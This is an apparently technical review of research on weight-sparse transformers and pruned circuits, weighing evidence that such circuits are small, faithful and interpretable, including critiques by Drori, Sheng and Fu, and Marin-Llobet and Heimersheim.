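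Better software could make training more efficient, and Gao and colleagues list several ideas. They also think computation is wasted on the many neurons that permanently stop activating during training. But they argue that even a chip designed for sparse models couldn't make them as efficient as dense models, because the chip would need extra space for wiring to carry each weight to its own destination. They conclude that training frontier models this way will be infeasible.

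Scale is already a problem well below that level. Gao and colleagues write in their abstract that going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable is a challenge. This is partly because adding nonzero weights at a fixed width makes the circuits larger, so the model has to get wider as well. In the largest model of the scaling series, 14.8 million of the 1.9 billion weights are nonzero, or about 1 in 128. A model with ten times as many nonzero weights, 148 million, would still be very small by current standards, but at the same density it would need 19 billion parameters.

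### Are small circuits easier to understand?

Gao and colleagues treat circuit size as a proxy, and they say that compact circuits don't fully capture what people mean by interpretability. Their three hand-explained circuits show one reason. Each consists of a few parts that also have many connections to the rest of the model:

| Circuit | Edges in the published diagram | Edges connecting its main parts to the rest of the model |
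|---|---|---|
| Closing quotes | 9 | 41 |
| Counting brackets | 4 | 283 |
| Tracking a variable's type | not given | 100 |

The bracket circuit's 283 edges exclude another 1,217 in the parts the researchers removed by hand. Gao and colleagues are optimistic about tracing the quote circuit from the weights alone, but they think the bracket circuit would probably be difficult to trace without prompts from the task. Pruning uses those prompts to decide which edges matter, so the size of the finished circuit doesn't reflect most of the work of finding it. This matters for anyone who hopes to interpret a model without knowing in advance which behaviour to look for.

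A small circuit can also have complicated nodes. Fully explaining a node requires accounting for how strongly it responds as well as when. Gao and colleagues tested how much these strengths matter by limiting each node in a circuit to two values, tuned for that node. Task loss rose from 0.15 to an average across tasks of roughly 0.25 to 0.5, depending on the model. Some circuits still worked, but others relied on finer differences in response strength.

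At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but generally performed worse with the switches. The results were very noisy, so this pattern may not hold up. If it does, it is probably because models with fewer connections pack more information into each node. For example, the strength of residual channel 1249 in the bracket circuit represents nesting depth. A circuit with separate on-off nodes for each depth would be larger but arguably easier to read.

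Other measurements support Gao and colleagues' view that sparse training makes a model's parts clearer. They found that sparser weights make activity in the residual stream more concentrated, with most values near zero and occasional large ones, a pattern they say tends to go with nodes that have a recognizable meaning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim looked at individual weights instead of circuits and conclude that the weights appear interpretable too.

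## Whether the circuits are sufficient and necessary

A small circuit explains a model's behavior only if the model uses that circuit to compute its answers. Gao and colleagues test this by ablation and conclude that their circuits are both sufficient and necessary for the tasks. To test sufficiency, they freeze every node outside the circuit at its average activation and check whether the model can still do the task. To test necessity, they freeze only the circuit's nodes and check whether performance collapses.

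Pruning searches for a set of nodes that reaches a task loss of 0.15, so the resulting circuits were almost certain to pass the sufficiency test. The small number of nodes they need is more informative.

Necessity is a fairer test than sufficiency, since pruning doesn't optimize for it. Gao and colleagues report that deleting a circuit "cripples" the model on its task, and that deleting a larger circuit hurts performance only slightly more. So the small circuits contain nodes the model needs for the task. That makes a fully separate backup unlikely, though a backup could still share some nodes with the circuit, such as the write to channel 83 in the quote circuit.

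A control would make this result stronger. Gao and colleagues don't describe comparing the damage with that from deleting the same number of other nodes, or with the damage to other tasks. Sheng and Fu made both kinds of comparison in their models of formal proofs. In one test, they deleted the nodes that a model used for combining two proof rules but not for applying either rule alone. Accuracy on the combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99%. In another test, deleting the weights that seemed most important for a task did more harm than deleting matched random weights in 16 of 18 cases, so weights that seem important can fail this kind of control.

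A high loss after deletion can also overstate the damage. Suppose a model without its quote circuit scores the double quote 5 points higher than the single quote when the double quote is right, and 1 point higher when the single quote is right. Its average loss is 0.66, close to the 0.69 of guessing, but a shift in the final scores like the one applied in pruning would reduce it to 0.13. Gao and colleagues don't say whether they allowed such a shift when they measured necessity.

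### The same nodes with a different explanation

Even a circuit that passes both tests may not work as described, because neither test uses the description. Gao and colleagues say that head 125 in the bracket circuit averages opening brackets over the text. If someone else said that the same nodes keep an exact count, the scores for sufficiency and necessity would be the same, even though the two explanations imply different behavior on long lists.

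The choice of nodes is also uncertain. Sheng and Fu cite work from 2026 that finds several structurally different circuits for the same task. The necessity test helps rule out an entirely separate second circuit, because with one the model should usually still be able to do the task without the first. The test helps less when the alternative circuits overlap.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a failure of another method, which explains a model by training a replacement for its MLP blocks. In a toy model whose true mechanism was known, the replacement could turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step computations and still match the outputs. OpenAI's pruning keeps the model's own weights, so it can't fail in quite this way, but the example shows that matching outputs is weak evidence of how many steps a model uses. This matters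 for the variable-type circuit because the main claim about it is that the model uses two steps.

### Causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues judge their circuits by a stricter standard as well, which comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022. The idea is that an explanation implies that certain activations could be swapped without changing the model's behaviour. There are two kinds of swap:

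- If two activations have the same meaning, they should be interchangeable. In the quote circuit, the value of channel 460 at one `("` should work just as well in any other prompt with a `("`.
- If a node is irrelevant, any value it takes on other text should do. Gao and colleagues apply this to every value the node takes in the pretraining data.

Causal scrubbing makes both kinds of swap throughout the model at once, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of texts. The score is 100% if the loss stays at its normal level and 0% if it rises to the loss the model would have with shuffled labels.

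Redwood Research tried this on its own explanations. One explained how a small transformer checks whether parentheses balance, partly by computing the proportion that are open, which is similar to the averaging in OpenAI's bracket circuit. Two partial versions of the explanation scored 88% and 84%, while the full version scored 72%. The full version is more specific, so it permits more swaps and has more ways to fail. For induction heads in a two-layer model, the simple textbook explanation recovered only 35% of performance. Adding more paths for information raised this to 86%.

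OpenAI's circuits don't fully meet either condition. Gao and colleagues say the circuits meet the first on some tasks but "by no means uniformly". On the second, they found in early experiments that random replacements disrupted a circuit much more than averages did.

Noise is one likely reason. Suppose a circuit scores the right answer 2 points above the wrong one, which gives a loss of 0.13. If 10,000 supposedly irrelevant nodes each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total noise has a standard deviation of 1. The average loss then rises to about 0.18, above the target. Freezing those nodes at their averages removes the noise, so the test runs the circuit with less noise than it has in the real model.

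It isn't obvious how much failing a test like causal scrubbing should count against a circuit. Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* calls such ideas promising but "possibly too strict". Buck Shlegeris, one of the creators of causal scrubbing, later argued that explanations score badly because they really are unimpressive. The poor scores helped persuade Redwood Research to give up interpretability work. But another researcher replied that explanations of toy networks for modular arithmetic had held up quite well, so the standard isn't impossible to meet.

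The abstract of OpenAI's paper says the work validates its circuits "with considerable rigor", which seems fair compared with earlier circuits made of such small parts. But the main text overstates the evidence when it says mean ablation verifies that the circuits faithfully implement the model's computations. An appendix says the circuits are "by no means maximally faithful", and the paper's list of limitations adds that full confidence will require some variant of causal scrubbing.

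### Giving each node only two values

The evidence on the first condition comes from the experiment that limited each node to two values, which Gao and colleagues call binarization. A step function replaces each activation $x$:

$$\psi(x)=\begin{cases}\ell & \text{if } x<(\ell+r)/2\\ r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the circuit still works, an explanation only has to cover when each node is high or low.

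To find starting values for $\ell$ and $r$, the researchers tried splitting each node's observed range at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way up. They used the average activations on either side of each split as candidate values and kept the pair that reduced performance least. Training then hardened a smooth curve into the step function, which gave the circuit time to adapt.

Gao and colleagues say they can "often" binarize a task. If every circuit either kept its loss of 0.15 or did no better than guessing, the best models' average loss of about 0.25 would mean that about four-fifths of their circuits kept their loss, and the worst models' average of 0.5 would mean that about a third did. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, wider ones tended to do better, though the results were noisy.

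Binarization is easier to pass than the first condition of causal scrubbing because each side gets a single tuned value instead of any value seen on that side. But it is also stricter, because it allows only two meanings per node. A node that distinguishes text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list would fail, even though it is easy to understand.

The quote classifier, channel 460, also has three states, one for each mark and one for ordinary words. If it were limited to two values, ordinary words would have to share a value with one of the marks. The circuit might still work, because its attention head mostly ignores ordinary words. An explanation can therefore be right even if the circuit fails this test, and passing doesn't show that a node's two values mean what the researchers think they mean.

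### The case for freezing nodes at their averages

Redwood Research has three objections to mean ablation. Replacing activations with their averages can put the model in an unnatural state, affect its performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model may rely on. For example, a channel that is 2 inside double-quoted strings and −2 inside single-quoted ones might have an average near zero, a value it never takes inside a string.

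Gao and colleagues reply that an unnatural value matters only if the circuit depends on the frozen node, and that even then it should hurt performance much more often than it helps. They argue that unpredictable effects should also make the circuits look worse on average. They accept that lost variation is a risk, and say that the necessity test reduces it but does not eliminate it.

This reply is unconvincing because pruning doesn't choose the frozen nodes at random. It searches through many combinations and keeps those that lower the loss, so it may well find the rare ones that help. A constant can't carry information about the prompt, but it can change what other nodes do. Suppose a neuron responds to quote marks, but other nodes normally hold its input too low for it to fire. Freezing those nodes at their averages could raise the input enough for the neuron to distinguish the two prompts,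 which it never did in the full model. In Drori's experiments, some nodes do change their role after pruning, though the pruned nodes are set to zero rather than to their averages.

The choice of constant matters. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) introduces a method that freezes each part at whatever constant gives the lowest loss, which produces smaller circuits with lower losses than earlier kinds of ablation. Gao and colleagues don't tune their constants this way, so the constants can contribute less to a pruned circuit's low loss.

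The choice of data to average over also matters. The post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* argues that the kind of ablation determines which task a circuit has to perform. An average over quote-task prompts would keep whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a string is open. Gao and colleagues average over ordinary Python code, so the circuit has to compute more of that information itself.

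A commenter on Drori's post suggests a way to make the test harder to exploit. After pruning chooses which nodes to keep, a second optimizer chooses which of the others to freeze and which to leave running, to make the loss as high as possible. It makes one choice for a whole batch of prompts, so that it can't exploit noise in a particular prompt. A circuit that depends on a lucky combination of constants should then fail the test.

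### What activation patching misses

The main alternative that Gao and colleagues consider is activation patching, which gives each discarded node its value from the other prompt in the pair instead of an average. These values are more natural than averages because they come from real text, but they preserve any information the two prompts share.

Patching would miss the name-copying step in `set_or_string` when both prompts use the same variable name. For example, one prompt might start with `total = set()` and the other with `total = ""`, and both end with `total`. The table shows what remains in the model after a node is removed.

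| Information the node carried | After activation patching | After mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| The type of `total` | the opposite type | no particular type |
| The name `total` | `total`, as before | no particular name |

A circuit can leave out the step that copies the variable's name and still score well under patching, because patching never disturbs the name. Mean ablation removes the name, so the pruned circuit has to include that step. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores with patching, but the circuits were "qualitatively unsatisfying".

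The same reasoning applies to the fixed-name task, where every prompt uses `current`. Pruning with patching could have discarded all the parts that match names. Pairing prompts with different names would fix this, as would the random swaps in causal scrubbing.

Patching is still a reasonable way to check one node at a time, which is how Gao and colleagues used it on the finished circuits.

### Which evidence should count for most

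The table ranks the kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Does it test the full model? | Does it test the explanation? | Did pruning optimize for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions about new prompts | yes | yes | no |
| Changing one node in the full model | yes, apart from that node | yes, for that node | no |
| Necessity | yes, apart from the circuit | no | no |
| Sufficiency | no | no | yes |

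Predictions about the unpruned model come first because they can fail in ways that pruning could not have prevented. They can also distinguish between explanations that involve the same nodes, as when the long-list test distinguishes averaging from exact counting.

A good causal scrubbing score would be among the strongest evidence for a circuit, but the circuit would still need to be tested on new prompts. Redwood Research points out that the method can't distinguish two features that always vary together in the data. For example, if all the lists had the same length, it couldn't distinguish an average from a count.

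Predictions are also limited as evidence, because researchers choose which ones to test and a correct prediction may fit several explanations. A prediction is most convincing when an experiment also shows that changing the relevant node changes the result.

By this ranking, the bracket circuit has the best single piece of evidence, because the long-list failure occurs in the full model. Gao and colleagues are nevertheless more confident about the quote circuit. Readers can follow its arithmetic through all nine edges, but that arithmetic describes the circuit with everything else frozen. If the full model also made the apostrophe mistake, the quote circuit would have the same kind of evidence as the bracket circuit.

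## Evidence that pruning can misdescribe the model

Jacob Drori published *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* in February 2026 as part of an Anthropic fellowship. It tests how misleading pruned circuits can be by repeating OpenAI's method on new models and comparing the circuits with the full models they came from. The circuits were small and looked easy to interpret, but several worked in ways that the full models don't.

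### The same method on English stories

Drori trained one dense and three sparse models, each with two layers, on 2 billion tokens of simple English stories.

| Residual channels | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | all (dense) | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

The three tasks are again choices between two continuations:

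- **Pronouns.** After "when leo ran to the beach," the model should choose "he" over "she".
- **Indirect objects.** After "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", it should choose "him", the pronoun that matches the first name.
- **Question marks.** It should end a short sentence with a question mark or a period, as appropriate.

Drori measured circuit size in nodes, which avoids the built-in advantage sparse models have when counting edges. On the pronoun and indirect-object tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

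This mostly supports OpenAI's main result. The sparse models are 8 to 32 times as wide as the dense one, yet their circuits usually needed fewer nodes. But a wider model also gives pruning more combinations of nodes to choose from, which could make small circuits easier to find whether or not the model uses them. The comparison is also looser than OpenAI's, because the models have different numbers of nonzero weights and Drori doesn't report matching them on pretraining loss.

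### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori tested whether pruning could find a circuit that shouldn't exist by keeping the pronoun prompts but changing the correct answers. The correct next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's name. Stories don't continue like this, so the full model should not have learned the task.

Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a task loss below 0.05. The loss covered the whole vocabulary, so the circuit typically gave the nonsense word a probability of more than 95%. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

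This is less surprising given how many circuits pruning can choose from. If Drori's models have the same proportions as OpenAI's, the narrowest sparse one has about 22,500 nodes, and there are about $10^{98}$ ways to choose 30 of them. The task only requires sorting ten names into two groups and linking each group to a word. Pruning works like training, except that it selects which nodes to keep instead of adjusting weights. Drori cites earlier work in which similar masks gave good results on vision tasks even though the model's weights were random.

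Part of the nonsense circuit probably exists in the full model, which can already tell men's names from women's. Pruning may have reused that ability and added only the link to two unrelated words. The result therefore casts more doubt on the steps that turn a distinction into an answer than on the distinction itself.

Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed three times as many nodes. The same control would be useful for OpenAI's tasks. For example, researchers could prune the quote model to predict `import` after a double-quoted string and `while` after a single-quoted one. If that took hundreds of nodes, the 12-node quote circuit would be much more convincing than if it took 20.

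### A missing attention pattern

One of Drori's pronoun circuits uses a single attention head to move information between tokens. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes, so within it the head attends to every token equally.

The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over all the tokens carries only the gender of the name. Drori says the full model couldn't have worked this way. This is probably because the head's other value channels carry information about other words, which equal attention would mix in. Pruning turns off those channels, so the circuit can work without picking out the name.

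Equal attention also weakens the signal. In a seven-token prompt, the name gets a seventh of the attention instead of most of it. The circuit must then amplify the weakened signal, which the normalization step described below can do.

### Nodes that change their meaning

Drori also compared how individual nodes behave before and after pruning, and gives three examples of nodes that changed.

| Node | In the pruned circuit | In the full model |
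|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, node 1651 (indirect objects) | negative on women's names | positive on men's names |
| Layer 1, attention output 244 (indirect objects) | positive if the first name is a woman's, negative if it is a man's | doesn't depend on the first name at the last token |
| Layer 1, MLP output 1455 (question marks) | negative on questions, about zero otherwise | doesn't separate questions from statements at the last token |

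The change in node 1651 is fairly mild. Its value is higher for men's names than for women's in both the circuit and the full model, so it could be used by a later node to distinguish gender in either one. The changes in the other two nodes are more serious. The circuit uses each of them to choose its answer, but in the full model neither carries information about the right answer at the token where the model has to answer.

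A node can change like this because it adds up many inputs, and pruning removes some of them. Suppose one input adds 2 to node 244 after a woman's name and subtracts 2 after a man's, and another does the opposite. The total is always zero, so the node carries no information about gender. If pruning removes the second input, the node perfectly distinguishes women's names from men's.

Someone who looked only at the pruned circuit would label the node "gender of the first name", which is wrong for the full model. Drori's circuit viewer can also show the same node in the full model, which makes the mistake easy to catch.

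### Different rules with the same answers

In the indirect-object prompts that Drori used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore answer correctly either by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the one that doesn't match the second name. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

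| Prompt | Correct | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | him | her |

Drori pruned the model with 3,072 channels 100 times, changing only the starting masks and the order of the data. In 77 runs the circuit reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, so they implemented only the wrong rule. They appear as a large spike in Drori's histogram, but Drori gives no exact count. The full model was right 81% of the time on same-gender prompts, which would be impossible if it used only the wrong rule.

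The full model may still use that rule a little. Its accuracy was 89% on opposite-gender prompts, 8 points higher than on same-gender ones. If only the first name mattered, the gender of the second shouldn't affect accuracy. The wrong rule may be a small part of what the model does, which pruning made look like the whole mechanism. Same-gender prompts could also be harder for some unrelated reason.

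In both cases, a researcher who ran pruning once could have found either rule. OpenAI's much longer search for each circuit doesn't solve this problem, because it favors small circuits with low loss, and both rules can produce them. Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would eliminate the wrong rule here, but only because Drori knew which alternative to look for.

### How normalization amplifies a weak signal

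Before the final matrix reads the residual channels, a normalization step divides each of the $d$ channels by their overall size:

$$\hat{x}_i=\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

Pruning shrinks the denominator in this step, so the step amplifies whatever remains. Zhang limited the same effect in image classifiers. Drori confirmed that the vector after the last layer was smaller in the pruned models.

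For example, suppose that 20 nodes in the full model each add 0.1 to a channel that favours the right answer. The channel reaches 2, and if the overall size of the vector is 4, its normalized value is 0.5. In a circuit that keeps only two of these nodes, the channel reaches 0.2. But if pruning has also reduced the overall size to 0.4, the normalized value is still 0.5, so the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does, with a tenth of these nodes.

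To prevent this amplification, Drori ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved the denominators from all of its normalization steps, and used them in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, as one would expect if the small circuits had relied on amplification.

However, freezing the denominators did not reliably lead to the right rule. On the indirect-object task, the new circuits did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels but worse in the one with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and suggests luck may have played a part, since all 100 runs for each model shared one set of tuned settings. Drori still thinks freezing is the right approach.

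The loophole makes a circuit incomplete, which is a different problem from using the wrong rule. In the example, the two remaining nodes do the same job as in the full model, but the circuit leaves out 18 others that help. Circuit size then measures how few nodes are enough after amplification, not how many the model normally uses.

OpenAI's circuits probably benefit less from the normalization step than Drori's. Drori set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues freeze them at their averages, so the deleted nodes still write to the vector and it should shrink less. But OpenAI's method also fits a scale to the final scores after pruning, which is a second source of amplification. Freezing the denominators might therefore change little in OpenAI's circuits unless that scale is also held constant.

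### Deleted nodes whose effects cancel

Lucius Bushnaq, who works on splitting a network's weights into simpler components, described a more general problem in a comment on Drori's post. When researchers can delete many nodes from a large network, they can get almost any result with very few remaining nodes, because the search only has to find groups of deleted nodes whose effects cancel in the right way. He reported seeing similar behaviour when pruning graphs of those weight components.

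A toy model with three nodes shows how pruning can misdescribe a model. On some prompt, node A adds 3 to the score of the right answer relative to the wrong one, node B adds 5, and node C subtracts 5. Deleting a node sets its contribution to zero.

| Deleted nodes | Score for the right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | correct |
| B and C | 3 | correct |
| B only | −2 | wrong |
| C only | 8 | correct |

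Pruning can delete nodes B and C and leave a circuit that contains only A. This circuit reproduces the full model's score exactly, but it omits the two nodes with the largest effects.

Bushnaq proposes using the adversarial test described earlier, or a simpler version that randomly chooses which nodes outside the circuit to delete. If the random version deletes B and C independently with a probability of one half each, the circuit fails a quarter of the time, when B is deleted and C is kept. The adversary would always choose that combination, so the circuit would always fail. A circuit that included both A and B would pass, because the answer is then correct with or without C. Faithful circuits found this way would often be larger.

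Bushnaq's group first trained its own decompositions with random deletions and later switched to adversarial ones. Bushnaq says adversarial deletions also remove the need to freeze the normalization. That makes sense, because the adversary can leave most of the model running, so the circuit can't depend on a smaller residual vector.

Drori's circuits seem to leave out important nodes. In another check, Drori deleted each node of the full model separately, ranked the nodes by how much the task loss rose, and looked for the top 20 in the circuit. Every circuit Drori examined did poorly. Many of the missing nodes were active on most tokens with no clear theme, and Drori suspects that they only keep other activations within their normal range, much as a constant would.

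That can't be the full explanation, because the same thing happened with mean ablation. Freezing a constant node at its average would change nothing, so the missing nodes must vary in a way that affects the result. They could be pairs like B and C, although the check doesn't show this.

### Circuits in models of formal proofs

The July 2026 study by Sheng and Fu found related problems in their larger models, which predict the steps of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Each task requires either one proof rule or a combination of several, and Sheng and Fu know exactly which, so they can compare a circuit with the structure of its task.

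In one control, Sheng and Fu tested how specific the circuits are. For each combined task, they kept only the circuits for the single rules it needs and deleted the rest of the model. They did the same with single-rule circuits that had little overlap with the right ones, and with random nodes. The table shows how many of the target predictions survived, for the type of circuit closest to OpenAI's.

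| Nodes left running | Dense model | Model with 75% of weights at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits for the right rules | 94% | 96% |
| Circuits for the wrong rules | 89% | 83% |
| Random nodes, matched for number and layer | 13% | 9% |

Circuits for the wrong rules did almost as well as circuits for the right ones, so the comparison with random nodes is too easy a test and makes the circuits look more specific than they are. Sheng and Fu think the tasks share cues in their format, which any of the circuits can use. A similar control for OpenAI's tasks would be to test the bracket circuit on another task from the same model.

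Sheng and Fu also show that two models can seem to share a circuit because of how a comparison breaks ties. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in a dense model's circuit and in a sparse model's, and measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. On prompts that both models solved, the overlap was 0.666. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the code broke these ties in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028.

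Repeated pruning of the same model gave more stable results. When Sheng and Fu compared the ten strongest groups of connections, the overlap between repeats was about 0.8. In the sparse model, however, selecting groups at random from each circuit's own candidates gave an overlap of about 0.76. The order of the groups was much more consistent than chance, so pruning does recover something stable, but the overlap figure alone would have exaggerated how stable the results were.

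The loss target can change which models appear to have the simplest circuits. At a target of 0.04, models that first trained on single rules and then on combinations had larger circuits than models that first trained only on single rules. At every target from 0.08 to 0.20, the order reversed. The comparison by Gao and colleagues depended less on the target, since the gap between sparse and dense circuits stayed about the same at every loss they tested.

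These results don't transfer directly to circuits with a dozen nodes. In Sheng and Fu's sparse models, 25% to 90% of the weights are zero, a much smaller share than in OpenAI's. At a loss target of 0.12, their average circuit contained about 42,000 nodes, nearly a quarter of the model. A circuit that large may well be able to do other tasks too. The study is better evidence that circuit claims need strong controls than that OpenAI's three explanations are wrong.

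### What carries over to the code circuits

Drori says the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. That is a fair reading, since the problem comes from searching for a small set of nodes with a low loss. Both projects do this with nearly the same algorithm.

The biggest difference is that Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of using mean ablation, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. Drori now thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though a task as simple as matching a pronoun would then have needed about 100 nodes. OpenAI's circuits may therefore be more faithful than Drori's. But the cancelling trick works with either kind of ablation, and *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method can strongly affect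 a circuit's score.

OpenAI's team doesn't appear to have published a formal reply. One commenter on the post is probably a member of the team, since they compare the results with "our experiments". They call the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change "very crisp". They are surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, because they had generally found the opposite, and wonder what would happen in models trained without normalization.

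Gao and colleagues also checked their three circuits by hand more thoroughly than Drori did, and some of those checks address the same problems. For the quote circuit, they held the query constant in the full model and found that the head still provided most of its benefit. Drori's pronoun circuit would probably have failed a similar test, because its head relies on attending to the name.

This problem is more likely to affect the bracket circuit. Its first attention head appears to have no query or key nodes in the circuit, and any head attends to all tokens equally when its query and key nodes are frozen. Pruning could therefore have produced the averaging in the diagram, just as it produced the equal attention in Drori's pronoun circuit. The best evidence against this is that the full model fails on long nested lists, as averaging predicts. Plotting this head's attention in the full model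 would also help, since it should be nearly equal across tokens if the averaging explanation is right.

The variable-type circuit is the least well supported as a description of the full model, because no predictions based on it have been confirmed in that model. Its two attention heads could have changed roles during pruning, as Drori's node 244 did.

The claim that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller than dense ones needs a separate check. Drori proposes finding a better measure of faithfulness, pruning to optimize for it, and then comparing sparse and dense models again. Both kinds of circuit would probably grow. The ratio would fall if the sparse circuits grew by a larger factor, which is possible because pruning has more nodes to exploit in wide sparse models. It could also rise, since nodes in dense models have many more connections through which their effects can cancel.

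## Whether the parts keep their meaning outside the tasks

A part of a circuit can have a clear role in its task and other roles in other text. Suppose a residual channel's value rises on both double quotes and the keyword `lambda`. If none of the quote prompts contains `lambda`, the channel appears to detect only quotes, but that label is wrong for much ordinary code. Sparse training is meant to prevent this by giving each concept its own channel or neuron. A node that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

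### Channel 83 on ordinary code

Gao and colleagues report that some nodes of the quote circuit, but not all, mean the same thing across all the pretraining data. Their detailed example is the write to channel 83 in layer 10, which carries the circuit's answer. The written value is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere.

The researchers sorted code samples by this activation and printed some from several points in the range, including the middle and the most extreme 0.1% at each end. Looking only at the extremes could be misleading, because a node whose strongest activations are all on quotes might respond more weakly to many other things.

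The task's strings all open right after a parenthesis, but the samples with strong activations also include a list of double-quoted numbers and dictionary keys in single quotes, so the node seems to track strings in general. The node also sums the output of every head in layer 10, so no other head in that layer can be writing much unrelated information to channel 83, though other layers still could.

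Gao and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this node and that others are less clean. The circuit has only 12 nodes, so they could have reported how many passed, but they didn't. They show no comparable samples for the bracket or variable-type circuits.

Gao and colleagues also print samples for a few randomly chosen residual reads from one of their models, after removing dead nodes, and call these "somewhat interpretable". This is weak evidence, because they don't score the nodes and it is easy to see a theme in a handful of snippets. But the sample may make the models look less interpretable than they are, since Gao and colleagues suspect that the minimum of four weights per neuron keeps some useless neurons alive.

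In the circuits for harder tasks, the researchers find concepts spread over several nodes that also do other jobs, though much less than in dense models. They suggest two possible reasons. A little superposition may be useful to a model however sparse it is, or the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels, while other methods use millions of learned features. Wider models would help only if the current ones are too narrow.

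### Edges that the circuits don't use

Every extra connection gives a part another way to take on a second role. The three circuits are easier to compare by edges per part, counting a query channel and its matching key channel as one part.

| Parts | Number of parts | Edges to the rest of the model | Edges per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing quotes | 4 | 41 | about 10 |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283 | about 47 |
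| Counting brackets, parts removed by hand | 59 | 1,217 | about 21 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | about 14 |

Gao and colleagues think the variable-type circuit "may be difficult" to understand without task data, which puts it between the quote circuit, the most promising of the three, and the bracket circuit, the least promising. The circuits' total edge counts follow the same order. But the parts of the variable-type circuit have only slightly more edges each than those of the quote circuit, so connections alone probably don't explain why it is harder to understand. The comparison is also rough because the quote circuit comes from a different model.

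Most edges connected to the quote and bracket nodes lie outside the published circuits, but an unused edge doesn't necessarily mean that a node represents a second concept. If the edge leads out of the node, the node may have a single meaning that several later parts of the model use. An unused edge leading into a node is more concerning because it can make the node respond to something new, though the new input may be another form of the same concept, such as a quote mark after an equals sign. Telling these cases apart requires examining what the individual edges do on ordinary code.

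### Writing a rule for each weight

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this automatically for a sample of nonzero weights from the MLP blocks of four models. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large body of text and recorded how much its prediction changed at each token. They then gave a language model (Gemini 3 Flash) the tokens where the prediction changed most, with eight tokens of context on each side. Gemini wrote up to 100 candidate rules, each a short Python function meant to determine whether the weight matters at any given token.

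To score a rule, they kept the weight at zero except where the rule applied. Let $C_0$ be the intact model's loss, $C_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $C_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where rule $f$ applies. Then

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{C_f-C_0}{C_\varnothing-C_0}$$

A recovery of 1 means that the weight is needed only where the rule applies. The "inverse" is the same quantity with the weight restored only where the rule does *not* apply, so it should be near zero. The score is

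$$\min(\text{recovery},\;1-\text{inverse})$$

and a weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75.

Removing one weight in layer 6 of OpenAI's model raises the loss by 0.00042 nats per token. The rule "the current token is `import` or `from`" has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%, so the rule fully accounts for where the weight matters.

The inverse is meant to catch rules that are too broad, but it adds little. If a weight's effects at different tokens add up, the opposite rule recovers whatever the rule doesn't, so the two halves of the score are equal. The published values fit this closely, with a recovery of 0.34 and an inverse of 0.65 for one weight, and 0.94 and 0.07 for another. A separate limit excludes broad rules instead, by rejecting any rule that applies to more than half of all tokens. A rule that picked half the tokens at random would score about 0.5, well short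 of passing.

### How many weights pass

Each rule then had to work on text the language model hadn't seen. In the strictest test, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each rule on ten new slices of text and required its average score to be at least 0.75 and clearly above a baseline for uninterpretable weights.

| Model | Same text | One unseen slice | Ten unseen slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
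| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives rates for one unseen slice of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The later paper's title uses the more cautious "appear interpretable", which fits the stricter results better.

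The drop from 35.3% to 15.0% for OpenAI's model is large, but some of it may come from sampling, since the margins of error suggest samples of about 150 weights for the first two columns and 440 for the last. In the strictest test, 85% of the sampled weights failed. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation because they count zero weights as explained. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the rest pass, the total is 99.15%, and the unexplained 0.85% makes up most of the nonzero weights.

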